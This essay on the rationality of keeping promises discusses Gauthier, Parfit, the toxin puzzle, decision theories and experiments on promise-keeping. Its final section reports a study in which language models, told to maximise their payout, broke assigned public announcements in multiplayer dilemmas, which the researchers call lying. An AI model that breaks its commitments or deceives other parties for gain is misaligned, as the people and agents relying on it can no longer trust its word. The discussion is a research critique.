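Suppose a neighbour rightly judged Hume's second farmer to be someone who repays help, and helped him bring in his corn yesterday. The farmer now gets 2 if he helps in return and 3 if he stays at home. In *Assure and Threaten*, Gauthier (1994) leaves nothing else at stake. The farmer is indifferent to his neighbour, and he is selling his land and retiring to Florida, where he is unlikely to meet anyone from the community again. His trustworthy character has already brought him all the help it ever will, so acting on it now would mean a day's work for no benefit.

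The ordinary standard of rational choice, which Mintoff sets out in *Gauthier on Rational Cooperation*, is that a person ought to do whatever has a higher expected value for him than any alternative. By this standard, the farmer should stay at home. But if he had always followed it and his neighbour could tell, he would have harvested alone and got 1.

### The toxin puzzle

Kavka (1983), in *The Toxin Puzzle*, imagines a billionaire who will pay you a million dollars tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin will make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A brain scanner will check whether you have the intention. You can keep the money even if you then change your mind and don't drink the toxin.

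The million dollars is harder to earn than it sounds. If you plan to form the intention and drop it after midnight, you are planning not to drink, so you don't have the intention. You might accept a day's illness in exchange for the money, but by the afternoon you will either have the money or not, and drinking can't change that. You could sign a contract that gives all your money to a political party you oppose if you fail to drink, but the billionaire's terms forbid hypnosis and outside incentives like this one. As midnight approaches, all you can do is keep telling yourself that you will drink it.

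Kavka concluded that an intention is a disposition to act, based on reasons for acting, and not a command a person gives himself. The million dollars gives you a reason to intend to drink the toxin but no reason to drink it. *Reasons to Intend* treats the money as a non-standard reason because it comes from the value of having the intention, not from anything good about the act. Our reasons limit what we can intend, much as our evidence limits what we can believe. Few people could believe that Paris is in Spain just because someone offered to pay them for it.

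When the farmer asked for help, he was in much the same position as the person in Kavka's toxin puzzle. His neighbour corresponds to the scanner, a day's help to the million, and repaying that help to drinking the toxin. If Kavka is right, a farmer who expects to have no reason to repay can't sincerely promise to do so. A perceptive neighbour will see this and leave him to harvest alone, so the farmer doesn't benefit from having his intentions read.

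### Adopting a rule, being able to keep it, and being right to keep it

Three questions about the farmer are easy to confuse: whether it is rational for him to become someone who repays help, whether he can bring himself to repay it when the time comes, and whether he acts rationally if he does. If he took a pill that made him help the next day, taking it might be rational and he would certainly help, but it would still be an open question whether helping was rational.

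In the toxin puzzle, it would clearly be rational to form the intention to drink the toxin if you could, since a million dollars is worth a day's illness, but you may be unable to. Rudy-Hiller (2019) explains in *So why can’t you intend to drink the toxin?* that philosophers disagree about whether the obstacle is the nature of intentions or a rule of good reasoning. If it is only a rule of good reasoning, someone who reasoned badly enough could form the intention and win the million.

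Gauthier thought the three questions were connected. In his view, a rational person can't sincerely intend an act if he believes he will have sufficient reason not to do it. The farmer can therefore adopt the rule of repaying help only if he believes keeping it will be rational. Derek Parfit thought the questions could have different answers.

### The bomb and the coconut

In *Morals by Agreement*, Gauthier claims that an act is rational if it comes from a disposition that it pays to have. Parfit, in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, replies that it can be rational to acquire a disposition but irrational to act on it. He considers three versions of Gauthier's claim.

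According to (A), it is rational for someone to act on a disposition that he acquired because he reasonably believed it would make his life go better. Parfit imagines two men on a desert island who can read each other's characters. One regularly threatens to explode a bomb, hoping to make the other his slave. The other man can stay free only by becoming someone who ignores threats, since threatening such a person is pointless. He reasonably takes this gamble, but it goes wrong. In a momentary lapse, the first man threatens to blow them both up unless the other gives him a coconut. According to (A), it is rational for the other man to keep the coconut, even though he will die.

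Gauthier at first accepted this conclusion. He later moved to (B), which also requires the person to have reason to believe that acquiring the disposition made his life go better. The man who is about to die over a coconut no longer believes this, so he may hand it over. Parfit then supposes that the man's disposition to ignore threats once saved his life. Acquiring it therefore made his life go better, even if it kills him today, and (B) again implies that he should keep the coconut. Parfit adds that a rescue party has just landed on the beach, so the man would soon be free if he gave in.

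Under (C), it is rational to act on a disposition only if we have reason to believe that having it is making our lives go better now. This allows the man on the island to give up the coconut, but it also allows the farmer to break his promise. Being trustworthy benefited the farmer while he was arranging the deal. Now that he has received the help, he would do better to stop being trustworthy, if only for long enough to break his word. He still has reason to keep his promise if he is negotiating with someone else who is watching, but not if he can break it quickly and in secret, which is the kind of case Gauthier needed his argument to cover.

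Gauthier could say that a truly trustworthy farmer can't break his word, and that reason can't require the impossible. Parfit answers that only the farmer's own desires and dispositions stop him, so in the relevant sense he could have acted otherwise. The strength of his disposition may excuse him from some kinds of criticism, but it doesn't make keeping his word rational.

Another of Parfit's examples, Schelling's Case, involves a temporary disposition. A robber threatens to start killing a man's children unless the man opens his safe. Even if the man gives in, the robber may kill the whole family to avoid being caught. The man has a drug that will make him insane for a short time. If he takes it, threats will no longer work on him and he won't be able to call the police, so the robber has less reason to kill anyone. Taking the drug is rational, but under its influence the man beats his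 children because he loves them and burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them.

Gauthier objected that these acts benefit the man, since they convince the robber that he is immune to threats. Parfit therefore supposes that the robber saw him take the drug and knows what it does. The acts now do only harm, but they still result from a disposition that is worth having, so Gauthier's view makes them rational. This is very hard to accept, and it shows that the view counts too many acts as rational. Perhaps Gauthier could count an act as rational only if the person is still deliberating in some recognisable way, which the man on the drug is not. That would not help with the man on the island, because he can deliberate perfectly well and the view would still require him to die over a coconut.

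Gauthier also argued, in a debate with David Lewis about nuclear deterrence, that if a policy is rational, the actions it requires can't be irrational. Parfit replies that such a policy succeeds because of the intention or disposition, not the acts. The farmer got his neighbour's help because he was disposed to repay it. Actually repaying it gains him nothing and is an unwelcome side effect of a disposition that was worth having.

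### A theory that recommends its rival

Parfit calls the standard view S and Gauthier's view G. Under S, whether an act is rational depends on its expected benefit to the agent, while under G, an act is rational if it comes from a good disposition. On both views, the farmer should become trustworthy if he can, because acquiring that disposition is itself an act with good consequences. The views differ only on whether he then acts rationally when he repays the help.

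Gauthier's original argument started from S. If people believed G, they would find it easier to become trustworthy, which would benefit them. Under S, it is therefore rational for them to believe G, and Gauthier concluded from this that G was the true theory.

Shelly Kagan objected in a letter to Parfit that the argument fails whether or not S is true. S and G are incompatible, so if S is true, G is false. If S is false, G may be true, but it gets no support from the fact that a false theory implies that we should believe it.

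Gauthier later stopped using S as a premise, but Parfit thinks his main argument was still that believing G would be good for us. This would give us a practical reason to acquire the belief, but it has no bearing on whether G is true. Gauthier imagined a demon who rewards people for holding certain beliefs about rationality, and he agreed that such beliefs could be false. In Parfit's version, the demon rewards the belief that nobody acts rationally unless he is called Bertie and is wearing a pink bow tie.

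Parfit allows that G might be a useful illusion. A farmer who thinks that repaying help is irrational may need hypnosis to become trustworthy, while one who thinks it rational may be able simply to decide to repay. But it is hard to believe something merely because the belief would be useful. And if G is only useful, Gauthier has shown at most that it is useful to believe that keeping promises is rational, not that this belief is true.

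### Gauthier's reply

In *Assure and Threaten*, Gauthier answers an objector who, he says, might be Parfit. The objector treats actions like beliefs, which can be useful but false because their truth doesn't depend on their usefulness. Gauthier denies that single actions have to meet a similar independent standard. He thinks an action is rational if a rational way of deliberating supports it, and a way of deliberating is rational if using it makes the agent's life go as well as possible, taking into account the actions it makes possible as well as those it recommends. A farmer who judges each action separately can't sincerely assure his neighbour that he will repay him, so he loses an option that other people have.

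Kagan's objection doesn't apply to this argument, because Gauthier no longer derives his theory from S. Parfit could still say that Gauthier has only shown which ways of deliberating are useful, and has then called their results rational. Their basic disagreement seems to be about whether someone could reason perfectly and do worse because of it. Gauthier finds this absurd, while Parfit finds it unsurprising, since anyone can be unlucky enough to meet someone who rewards irrationality.

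The farmer would do best if he gave a sincere assurance and then broke it. Gauthier agrees that the farmer could do both, but says he can't choose both together, because he can't give a sincere assurance while intending to break it. He also can't plan to weigh his reasons differently after his corn is harvested, because he would know today what he would decide then. The best course he can choose is to give the assurance and keep it, which is worth 2.

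Gauthier thinks a person should keep his word if he expects to be better off doing so than if he had made no commitment at all, and may break it otherwise. The farmer should repay the help, because he gets 2 by doing so and would have got 1 without a deal. Someone who promises to meet a friend tomorrow, forgetting that he needs the day to prepare for an important interview, may break his promise. Someone who offers $100 for an object that the seller would have sold for $50 should still pay if he gains by the exchange. If he paid only when he still thought his offer had been the best he could have made, nobody would be wise to sell him anything on trust.

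By this test, it is rational to drink the toxin, since a day's illness and a million dollars are better than neither. Gauthier supports this with an imaginary machine. You lie tied to a couch all night with a tube in your mouth, and in the morning a time lock releases the toxin. If the billionaire accepted this as an intention to drink, the million dollars would be worth the miserable night and the day's illness. Making up your mind to drink would be better still, because you would avoid the night on the couch. Gauthier thinks it is "mad not to be the sort of person who would drink the toxin". However, the machine shows only that it would be rational to arrange to drink the toxin, which his opponents already accept. It doesn't show that you should drink if you are free not to, because you have no choice in the morning when you are tied to a couch.

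Threats fail Gauthier's test. He imagines two farmers who share the upkeep of a lane. One wants to stop contributing, so the other threatens to let the whole lane fall into disrepair. If the first farmer stops anyway, the second does better to maintain the lane alone than to carry out his threat. By carrying it out, he would make himself worse off than if he had never threatened at all. It is therefore irrational to carry out the threat, and a rational person who knows this can't make it sincerely. This led Gauthier to give up his earlier defence of nuclear deterrence. (A later section deals with bargainers who race to commit themselves to threats.)

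The test also rules out some useful promises. Suppose a farmer gets 5 if he harvests alone. If he and his neighbour help each other, he gets 8 with probability 0.8 and nothing with probability 0.2, an average of 6.4. If he is unlucky, repaying the help leaves him with 0, which is less than the 5 he would have got without the promise, so under the test he should break his word. His neighbour gets 9 by harvesting alone, 10 if he gives help and receives it in return, and 0 if he gives help and gets none back. If the farmer keeps his promise only when he is lucky, the neighbour gets 8 on average from the deal. This is less than he gets alone, so he refuses, although both would have gained from a firm promise.

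Gauthier's solution is to apply the test to policies as well as to single promises. If the farmer made ten such exchanges and always kept his word, he would expect to get 64 instead of 50. He can then repay his neighbour even in an unlucky year, because the policy as a whole benefits him. Similarly, a firm might rationally retaliate against a competitor who cuts prices, even when that retaliation loses money. Gauthier excludes "apocalyptic" threats, where failure would lose more than the whole policy could ever gain.

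Judging whole policies seems to bring back the coconut problem. If the man on the island would have died years ago without his policy of ignoring threats, adopting it made him better off, even if it kills him today. Gauthier admits that no theory can guarantee that a person's life will go best as judged from every point in time.

### What happens at the last step

Other philosophers have explained how a person might keep a rule when breaking it pays. Edward McClennen defended resolute choice in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). Duncan MacIntosh thinks a rational agent would change her preferences. Michael Bratman asks whether she would later regret abandoning her plan. In 2017, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares proposed functional decision theory, under which an agent should choose a general policy for the kind of situation she is in.

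The table shows what each account implies for a farmer who has already received help, a person who has already won the million, and someone whose threat has failed. It assumes that the threat was originally worth the risk and that nobody starts out feeling guilt or loyalty.

| Account | Repay the help? | Drink the toxin? | Carry out the failed threat? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge each act separately | No | No | No |
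| Gauthier's 1994 test | Yes | Yes | Only as part of a policy that still pays |
| Resolute choice | Yes | Yes | Yes, in its simplest form |
| Changed preferences (MacIntosh, in *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality*) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No regret (Bratman (2009), in *Toxin, Temptation, and the Stability of Intention*) | No | No | No |
| Functional decision theory | Yes, if the neighbour's help depended on predicting this decision | Yes, if the scanner predicts it | Yes, if the threat's success depended on a similar prediction |

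### Resolute choice

McClennen compares a resolute agent with a "sophisticated" one, who predicts her own future choices and adopts only plans she expects to carry out. A sophisticated farmer knows he would stay at home once his corn was in, so he makes no promise and gets a payoff of 1, unless he pays for an outside commitment device. A resolute farmer makes the promise, keeps it and gets 2. He helps because that was his plan and nothing unforeseen has happened.

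McClennen argues, in part, that the farmer gains from being resolute even from his later point of view. On the day of the second harvest, he would rather have received help that he must repay than have let his corn rot. But by then his corn is already in the barn, and it will stay there whether or not he repays the help. The comparison gives him reason to be glad he was resolute yesterday, but it doesn't show that he should be resolute today.

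Resolute choice is most attractive when changing one's mind would spoil a long project, and least attractive when following the plan no longer achieves anything. In its simplest form, it requires a leader to retaliate after her nuclear threat has failed to deter an attack, even though retaliation is now pointless. She can't justify backing down by citing new circumstances, because she knew when she made the threat that it might fail. Mele (1996), in *Rational Intentions and the Toxin Puzzle*, criticises Gauthier's and McClennen's answers to the toxin puzzle, focusing on how they connect rationally forming an intention with rationally acting on it.

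### Changing one's preferences

MacIntosh (1991), in *Preference's Progress*, argues that a disposition can't solve the farmer's problem if his preferences stay the same. Binmore asked what would stop people changing their disposition once others had trusted it. MacIntosh thinks Gauthier's own principle requires this change. If it is rational for the farmer to act on whichever disposition benefits him, he should stop being trustworthy as soon as he has been helped.

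Suppose the farmer instead acquires a disposition that he can't get rid of. He will then repay the help, but MacIntosh thinks the disposition merely causes the repayment and does not make it rational. By the same principle that made it rational to acquire the disposition, it would now be rational to abandon it if he could. MacIntosh thinks Gauthier's 1994 theory has the same problem, because once the neighbour has helped, the farmer does better to form a new intention and act on that.

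MacIntosh's solution is for the farmer to come to care about repaying people who help him. If breaking his promise would trouble him as much as desertion troubled the guilty soldier in the opening section, he repays the help because he now prefers to.

By his old preferences, the change is worth making, because it gets him 2 instead of 1. Once he has the help, he doesn't want to change back, because he would then stay at home, and his new preferences rank that below keeping his word. A new preference can therefore give him a reason to keep it, which a mere disposition can't.

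MacIntosh thus gives a person without a conscience a reason to acquire one. But keeping the rule is now best for the farmer by his own standards, so the rule is no longer non-ideal. Anyone who wanted to know whether a person can rationally act against her preferences will think MacIntosh has answered a different question.

It is also unclear how people could change what they care about just to win someone's trust. They can develop habits and choose their friends, but this takes years. Many philosophers would consider such a change bad faith. MacIntosh argues that this charge leads to contradictions, and he accepts his view's consequences for threats. It implies that a leader who wants to prevent a nuclear attack because she hates harm must come to prefer retaliation if the attack happens, even though retaliating would cause more harm.

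### Plans one would not regret keeping

Bratman gives more modest advice. He describes someone who enjoys a glass of wine with dinner and would enjoy a second, but knows that it would spoil his work afterwards (Bratman 2005). Suppose he plans to stop at one but, when the time comes, briefly prefers a second. By the standard of Bratman's essay *Toxin, Temptation, and the Stability of Intention*, first published in 1998, he has reason to keep to his plan if he would later be glad that he had and would regret giving it up. He expects that he would, so he refuses the second glass.

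Drinking the toxin fails this test. Anyone who drank it would wish she hadn't, since she would have had the money anyway. Bratman therefore thinks drinking it is irrational. A rational person who understands this can't intend to drink it either, so she has to give up the million.

The harvest case is awkward for Bratman. The farmer in Florida would look back and wish he had not helped his neighbour, because he would have got 3 instead of 2. He might feel otherwise if he cared about his promises or his neighbour, but Gauthier's story rules this out. The no-regret test explains how a person can cooperate with her own future self, since that self will share the benefits. It doesn't give her a reason to make a sacrifice when all the remaining benefits go to someone else.

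Hinchman (2017), in *What on Earth Was I Thinking*, proposes a different kind of regret, in which a person asks how she could ever have trusted her intention. Someone who keeps to a plan should be able to expect that she won't later feel this regret. Hinchman bases the stability of intentions on this trust in oneself. Bratman first based it on people's practical need for stable plans, and later on a theory of what gives their plans authority over them. The farmer may well trust himself to keep his word and still wish, once he reaches Florida, that he hadn't kept it.

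### Choosing a policy

In functional decision theory, an agent treats her decision as the output of a procedure that other people may have worked through in advance. She chooses the output that would be best given everything that depends on it, including their predictions. She decides as if she were choosing a program, as players in program equilibrium actually do, even though the other player has already acted.

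Suppose the neighbour predicts whether the farmer will repay his help, is right with probability a, and helps only if he expects repayment. A farmer whose policy is to repay help gets 2 when the neighbour predicts correctly and 1 otherwise, an average of 1 + a. A farmer whose policy is to stay at home gets 3 when the neighbour predicts wrongly and 1 otherwise, an average of 3 − 2a. Repaying help is the better policy if a is more than two thirds, the same accuracy that Gauthier's translucent agents need when nearly everyone is constrained.

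After receiving the help, the farmer knows that the neighbour predicted he would repay it. He repays it anyway because he is still choosing between a policy of repaying help and a policy of not repaying it, and repaying gets him more on average. He thinks that if his reasoning led him to stay at home, a neighbour who had followed it accurately would probably have left him to harvest alone. He believes this without thinking he can change the past.

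Functional decision theory gives the farmer a reason to repay help only if the neighbour's prediction depends on how the farmer actually decides. If the neighbour helped because the farmer's late father was honest, or because he helps everyone, the help did not depend on the farmer's decision, and the theory recommends that the farmer stay at home. The theory can also recommend cooperation in a simultaneous game between two people who reason in the same way, but strangers seldom know that they reason alike.

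In 2019, the philosopher William MacAskill described a case that is awkward for functional decision theory. You must take one of two open boxes. You can see a bomb in the left box, which will burn you to death if you take that box. The right box is empty and costs $100 to take. A predictor who errs only once in a trillion trillion times put the bomb there because she predicted that you would take the right box. If she had predicted that you would take the left box, she would have left it empty. Under functional decision theory, you should take the left box, which saves you $100 but burns you to death.

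Its defenders can reply that people with this policy almost never see the bomb, because the predictor almost always leaves the left box empty for them. These people save $100 nearly every time, and the defenders can argue that a policy shouldn't be judged by a rare failure. The man with the coconut could defend his policy of ignoring threats in a similar way. The argument gives him a good reason to adopt the policy before he is threatened, but it is much less persuasive once the other man is holding the detonator and a coconut would save them both.

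## Promises: what experiments with people and language models show

Gauthier's farmer is about to retire to Florida and has nothing to gain by keeping his word. Experimenters have put thousands of people in a similar position. Two strangers exchange messages, make one decision each and go home, usually without learning who the other was. People cooperate much more when they can talk beforehand, even though their promises aren't binding. People who cared only about the payoffs would ignore such promises, which game theorists call cheap talk.

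### How much talking helps

In *Conversation and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, Sally (1995) analysed 35 years of published prisoner's dilemma experiments and concluded that pure self-interest usually could not explain the results. Summarising his figures in 1998, the political scientist Elinor Ostrom wrote that face-to-face talk raised cooperation in single-round games by more than 45 percentage points on average.

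Balliet (2010), in *Communication and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, combined 45 estimates of communication's effect on cooperation and found an average of d = 1.01, where d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread within a group. By a standard conversion, an effect of this size would raise cooperation from 40 per cent to about 81 per cent. The effect was much larger for face-to-face discussion (d = 1.21) than for written messages (d = 0.46). Written messages would raise cooperation from 40 per cent to about 61 per cent.

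A newer and much larger analysis found similar results. *Institutions and Cooperation* (Jin, Spadaro and Balliet, 2024) covers 2,340 cooperation rates from experiments with nearly 230,000 participants. Of the nine features of a dilemma it examines, communication and sanctions (rewards and punishments) increased cooperation the most. In the regression reported in *Supplementary Information for Institutions and Cooperation*, the estimated effect of communication is 0.87 in log odds (95 per cent confidence interval 0.59 to 1.15), which would raise cooperation from 40 to about 61 per cent. The estimate for sanctions among strangers is only 0.31. This does not show that communication works better than sanctions, because the regression compares separate experiments and does not account for the size of the sanctions.

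These averages include much more than the effect of promises. People who talk face to face may come to like each other, or one may explain the game to the other. Some of the experiments also repeat the game, and then talk can help even selfish players. For example, in *Communication, Commitment, and Deception in Social Dilemmas* (Camera, Casari and Bigoni, 2010), strangers made public statements before playing an indefinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma. The statements could help players settle on one of that game's better equilibria, but a one-shot dilemma has no equilibrium better than mutual defection.

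### A written promise between strangers

*Promises and Partnership* (Charness and Dufwenberg, 2006) studied written promises in a one-shot game much like Hume's harvest. Player A can stay out, which gives both players $5, or trust player B. If she trusts him, B can either keep $14 and leave her with nothing, or take $10 and roll a die for her. The roll pays her $12 unless it shows a one, which averages $10. A selfish B would keep the $14, so A should stay out, although both would do better if she trusted him and he rolled.

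If A ends up with nothing, she can't tell whether B betrayed her or the die roll was unlucky, and the experimenters never tell her.

In some sessions B could first write A any message he liked. This raised the share of Bs who rolled from 44 to 67 per cent, a d of about 0.5, which is close to Balliet's average for written messages. It also raised the share of As who trusted B from 56 to 74 per cent. In a version where each player got $7 if A stayed out, messages from B raised the share of Bs who rolled from 25 to 49 per cent. Letting A write to B instead made no significant difference.

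Promises also made it profitable for A to trust B. Without messages, trusting B was worth about $4.40 to A on average, less than the $5 she could get by staying out. In the same version of the game, 75 per cent of the Bs who promised to roll did so, which made trusting them worth $7.50 on average.

More Bs rolled when they could write to A, so the promises did more than reveal which Bs were already trustworthy. A B who means to keep the $14 has good reason to promise to roll, because lying carries no penalty and may win A's trust. Yet of the 39 Bs who could write to A and then kept the money, only 10 had promised to roll. Most of the others seem to have been unwilling to lie, or at least didn't bother.

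*Comment on "Promises and Partnership"* reports a repetition of the experiment under a double-blind procedure, designed to remove any concern the Bs had about reputation or outside observers, including any wish to impress the experimenters. The results were statistically indistinguishable from the original ones.

### Disappointing someone, or breaking one's word

Charness and Dufwenberg proposed that people are guilt averse, meaning they feel guilty when they give someone less than they think that person expected. Suppose B thinks A expects him to roll with probability t. By his reckoning, she then expects $10t on average, and he lets her down by that amount if he keeps the money. If g measures how strongly B feels guilt, keeping the money is worth 14 − 10gt to him and rolling is worth 10, so he rolls if gt is greater than 0.4.

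If a B whose g is 0.5 thinks A puts the chance of his rolling at 50 per cent, keeping the money is worth 11.5 to him, and he keeps it. If a promise raises her estimate to 90 per cent, keeping the money is worth only 9.5, and he rolls. The promise gives him a reason to roll by raising A's expectations, so it has no effect on him if he knows that A doesn't believe it.

A simpler explanation is that people dislike breaking their word. If B finds breaking his word worse than losing 4, he will keep a promise to roll, whatever A expects.

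Either feeling works like the guilt that turned the soldiers' dilemma into a stag hunt. It changes B's preferences, so B isn't necessarily acting against them when he rolls. He gives up money, but the experiments don't measure everything he cares about, so they can't show whether he is resolute in McClennen's sense or has the kind of preference that MacIntosh recommends.

Charness and Dufwenberg found some support for guilt aversion in the players' beliefs. When B could write a message and staying out paid $5, Bs who rolled thought on average that As had put the chance of rolling at 73 per cent, while Bs who kept the money thought As had put it at 45 per cent. However, someone who has decided to roll may assume that others would expect it of him, in which case his decision explains his belief.

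Another of their results also suggests that expectations are not the whole story. Across both versions of the game, 79 per cent of the Bs who promised rolled, compared with 33 per cent of those who could have promised and did not. Yet their estimates of what As expected differed by only eight points, 63 against 55 per cent. (The experimenters asked about the average A who had trusted a B, so the estimates may miss some of what B thought his own partner expected.)

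A promise usually both commits the person who makes it and raises someone else's expectations. To tell which of these explains why people keep promises, an experimenter has to find people who would disappoint an expectation without breaking a promise of their own.

### Switching partners

Vanberg (2008), in *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?*, did this by switching partners after they had talked. His 192 subjects, students in Jena, played eight rounds and never met the same person twice. Each round went as follows:

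1. Two players exchange short written messages. Neither knows yet which of them will make the decision.
2. The computer chooses one of them as the decider.
3. In half the pairs, the computer gives the decider a new partner from another pair. He learns about the switch and can read the new partner's earlier conversation. She does not learn about it.
4. The decider either keeps €14 and leaves his partner with nothing, or takes €10 and gives her a five-in-six chance of €12.
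5. The partner guesses what he will do, and he guesses what her guess was. Both earn a little for accuracy.

Partners don't know whether they have been switched, so someone who has received a promise expects the same treatment whether or not a switch occurred. If deciders care only about their partner's expectations, they should be as generous to a new partner who received a promise from someone else as to the person they made a promise to. If they care about keeping their own word, they should be more generous to the person they made the promise to.

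The table shows what deciders did after promising to share. The middle column gives their estimate of how strongly the partner expected them to share, from 0 (certainly not) to 1 (certainly).

| The decider's partner | Estimated expectation | Shared |
|---|---|---|
| The person he had promised | 0.80 | 73% |
| A new partner who had received someone else's promise | 0.76 | 54% |
| A new partner who had received no promise | 0.62 | 52% |

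The first two groups of partners seemed to have similar expectations, but deciders shared far more often with partners they had made a promise to. The last two groups seemed to have clearly different expectations, yet deciders shared with them almost equally often. Both comparisons support the view that people dislike breaking their own word.

Vanberg analysed the data cautiously, treating each of his six sessions as a single observation. Overall, participants shared more often with original partners than with new ones, at 69 against 54 per cent. This difference still produced the largest test statistic possible with six sessions, which means that sharing was more common with original partners in every session.

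If 54 per cent of deciders would have shared even without a promise of their own to keep, the promise changed the decision of about four in ten of the rest. The other six in ten broke their word to someone they had just chatted with to gain an extra €4.

The experiment doesn't rule out every form of guilt aversion. People may feel guilty only about expectations they raised themselves, and a decider with a new partner could tell himself that someone else had misled her. Also, because 79 per cent of players promised to share if chosen, a decider who broke his promise was often betraying someone who had promised him the same. Vanberg's result may show loyalty to a mutual agreement more than respect for promises in general, though mutual agreements are what players in a prisoner's dilemma need.

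Later experiments suggest that expectations matter mainly when a promise has raised them. In *Testing Guilt Aversion* (2010), Tore Ellingsen and colleagues told deciders what their partners expected, in games without promises. These expectations were almost unrelated to how generous the deciders were. In *Promises and Expectations* (2017), Florian Ederer and Alexander Stremitzer varied how much promisors thought their partners were counting on them, and promisors who thought so more strongly were more likely to keep their word. The two explanations are therefore compatible. A promise creates an obligation to a particular person, and that obligation seems stronger if she is relying on it.

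This may be enough for Hume's farmers. With the usual payoffs, the first farmer should help if he thinks the chance that the second will help in return is above one half. If second farmers behaved like Vanberg's deciders, that chance would be 73 per cent after a promise. The soldiers have a harder problem because they choose at the same time, so each must feel bound by his own promise.

### Promises on television

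Belot, Bhaskar and van de Ven, who asked observers to predict what game-show contestants would do, also studied the contestants' promises in a 2010 paper. On this Dutch show, two contestants secretly chose whether to share a prize or take it. If both shared, each got half. If only one took it, he got everything, and if both did, they got nothing. The prizes were far larger than the few euros paid in laboratory experiments, so the temptation was greater. But it differs slightly from the soldiers' temptation, because a contestant who expects the other to take the prize gets nothing whatever he does.

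Contestants who volunteered a promise to share were about 50 percentage points more likely to share than those who did not. When the presenter asked for a promise, the answer did little to predict what the contestant would do. This makes sense if people dislike both lying and losing money. A contestant who plans to take the prize can avoid lying by talking about something else. Once the presenter asks him directly, he must either lie or announce his plan, so nearly everyone promises to share.

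The wording of a promise also helps predict whether a person will cooperate. In 2019, Uyanga Turmunkh, Martijn van den Assem and Dennie van Dolder published a study of *Golden Balls*, a British show with a similar final game. Contestants who made conditional or implied statements about sharing were less likely to share than those who promised outright. The researchers think that people who intend to defect prefer words they can later defend as true.

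We can't tell from the television shows how much of this is due to the promise itself, because promises weren't randomly assigned and the contestants who volunteered them may already have decided to share. The shows give good evidence that a voluntary, explicit promise helps predict sharing when a lot of money is at stake. The evidence that promising changes what people do comes from laboratory experiments with small stakes.

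### Announcements assigned to language models

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, tested nine language models from 2024 and 2025 in six one-shot games with three to five players. Two of the games have the structure of the prisoner's dilemma, but with more players. In the public goods game, which works like the one in CoopEval, each player has five tokens and can contribute any number. In the diner's dilemma, people split a restaurant bill equally, and each does better by ordering the expensive dish, even though all would be better off if everyone ordered the cheap one.

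The researchers assigned the models' promises instead of letting the models write them. In each prompt, they told the model what it had "publicly announced" and what the others had announced, instructed it to maximise its payout, and asked for its action. They tested every possible combination of announcements, asked each question five times and used the most common answer.

On average, the models departed from their announcements in 56.6 per cent of cases, with rates ranging from 29 per cent for Qwen3-30B to 68 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash. Not all of these departures were betrayals, because nobody would want some of the announcements kept. In the volunteer's dilemma, for example, everyone loses 5 unless somebody volunteers, and a volunteer gets 0. If all the players have announced that they won't volunteer, one who then volunteers saves herself and everyone else from the loss. Shi and colleagues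 call any departure from an announcement a lie, including this one.

They therefore sorted the broken announcements by who gained. On average, models broke their announcements 73 per cent of the time when they could benefit without harming the group, and 38 per cent of the time when they could benefit only at the group's expense.

Even the first figure includes some questionable behaviour, because the sorting assumes that the other players keep to their announcements. Suppose two players announce that they will volunteer. Either can gain 1 by backing out, and the researchers count this as harmless because they assume the other will still volunteer. If both back out, everyone loses 5.

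The public goods game is the clearest test of whether models keep a promise when doing so lowers their own payoff. The table shows how often they broke their assigned pledges.

| Model in Shi and colleagues | 3 players | 4 players | 5 players |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-235B (each) | 83% | 83% | 83% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83% | 82% | 82% |
| GPT-5-nano | 50% | 49% | 51% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42% | 49% | 48% |
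| Llama-3.3-70B | 41% | 35% | 36% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 36% | 31% | 21% |
| Qwen3-30B | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The assigned pledges ran from 0 to 5 tokens. A model that always kept all its tokens would break five of the six possible pledges, or 83 per cent, and honour only the pledge of 0. Four of the models did almost exactly this, so their pledges had practically no effect on them. Whenever a model broke a pledge in this game, it contributed less than it had announced.

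The other five models kept many pledges that lowered their payout, even though the prompt told them to maximise it. They may have done so only because they were repeating a number they saw in the prompt, not because they were more honest. Qwen3-30B, which kept every pledge, also tended to stick to its announcements in a game where the group's reward depends on its least hard-working member and anyone who works harder than that member wastes the extra effort. In about four out of five of its decisions there, it stuck to its announcement although it could have gained by departing from it without harming the group.

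A player who often breaks its announcements is not necessarily selfish either. In the diner's dilemma with three players, Llama-3.3-70B broke its announcement two thirds of the time, usually by announcing the expensive dish and then ordering the cheap one.

Shi and colleagues also had another model, GPT-5.1, rate the explanations that accompanied about 20,000 broken announcements. About half of the explanations did not mention the announcement. The share was 83 per cent for GPT-5-mini and 19 per cent for Qwen3-235B. The researchers conclude that most of this promise-breaking is unreflective pursuit of payoffs rather than deliberate deception. That may be right, but the prompt asked for only brief reasoning, and a model can take account of something without mentioning it. The records also contain some oddities, such as a published example in which Qwen3-30B argues for keeping its promise to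 catch no fish, but the recorded action is to catch five.

Another test, *GT-HarmBench* (2026), looks at how models respond to another party's promises. In some prompts, the other party intends to take a certain action, and in others it has signed a binding contract to do so. Some versions add that the other party has a good record of keeping its commitments. Comparing a model's answers could show whether it trusts a contract more than a bare statement. In a prisoner's dilemma, though, even a model that fully trusts the contract has no selfish reason to cooperate, because the contract binds only the other party.

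### Comparing people with models

Vanberg's deciders broke 27 per cent of their promises to their original partners, and the models departed from 57 per cent of their announcements. These figures are not comparable, because the people chose their own words, faced a partner who stood to lose real money, and were not told to maximise their earnings. The models were given announcements they had not chosen, many of them pointless to keep, and had a stated goal that conflicted with keeping those that would lower their payoffs.

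Shi and colleagues argue that a model that breaks assigned commitments would probably break its own too. Experiments with people give some reason to doubt this. In Vanberg's experiment, someone else's promise had almost no influence on deciders, and on television, promises made on request did not predict behaviour well. People might well ignore an announcement an experimenter made on their behalf, yet keep one they made freely. It would be useful to have people play the models' games under the same instructions.

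Another limitation of the model study is that Shi and colleagues gave the models an announcement every time, so their results can't show whether announcements made the models more or less cooperative. Charness and Dufwenberg could conclude that messages increased cooperation among people because they also ran the game without them. The model study does show that several models, when told to maximise their payout, don't treat an assigned pledge as binding. Anyone relying on such a model would do better with an enforceable contract or a mediator, both of which greatly increased cooperation in CoopEval.

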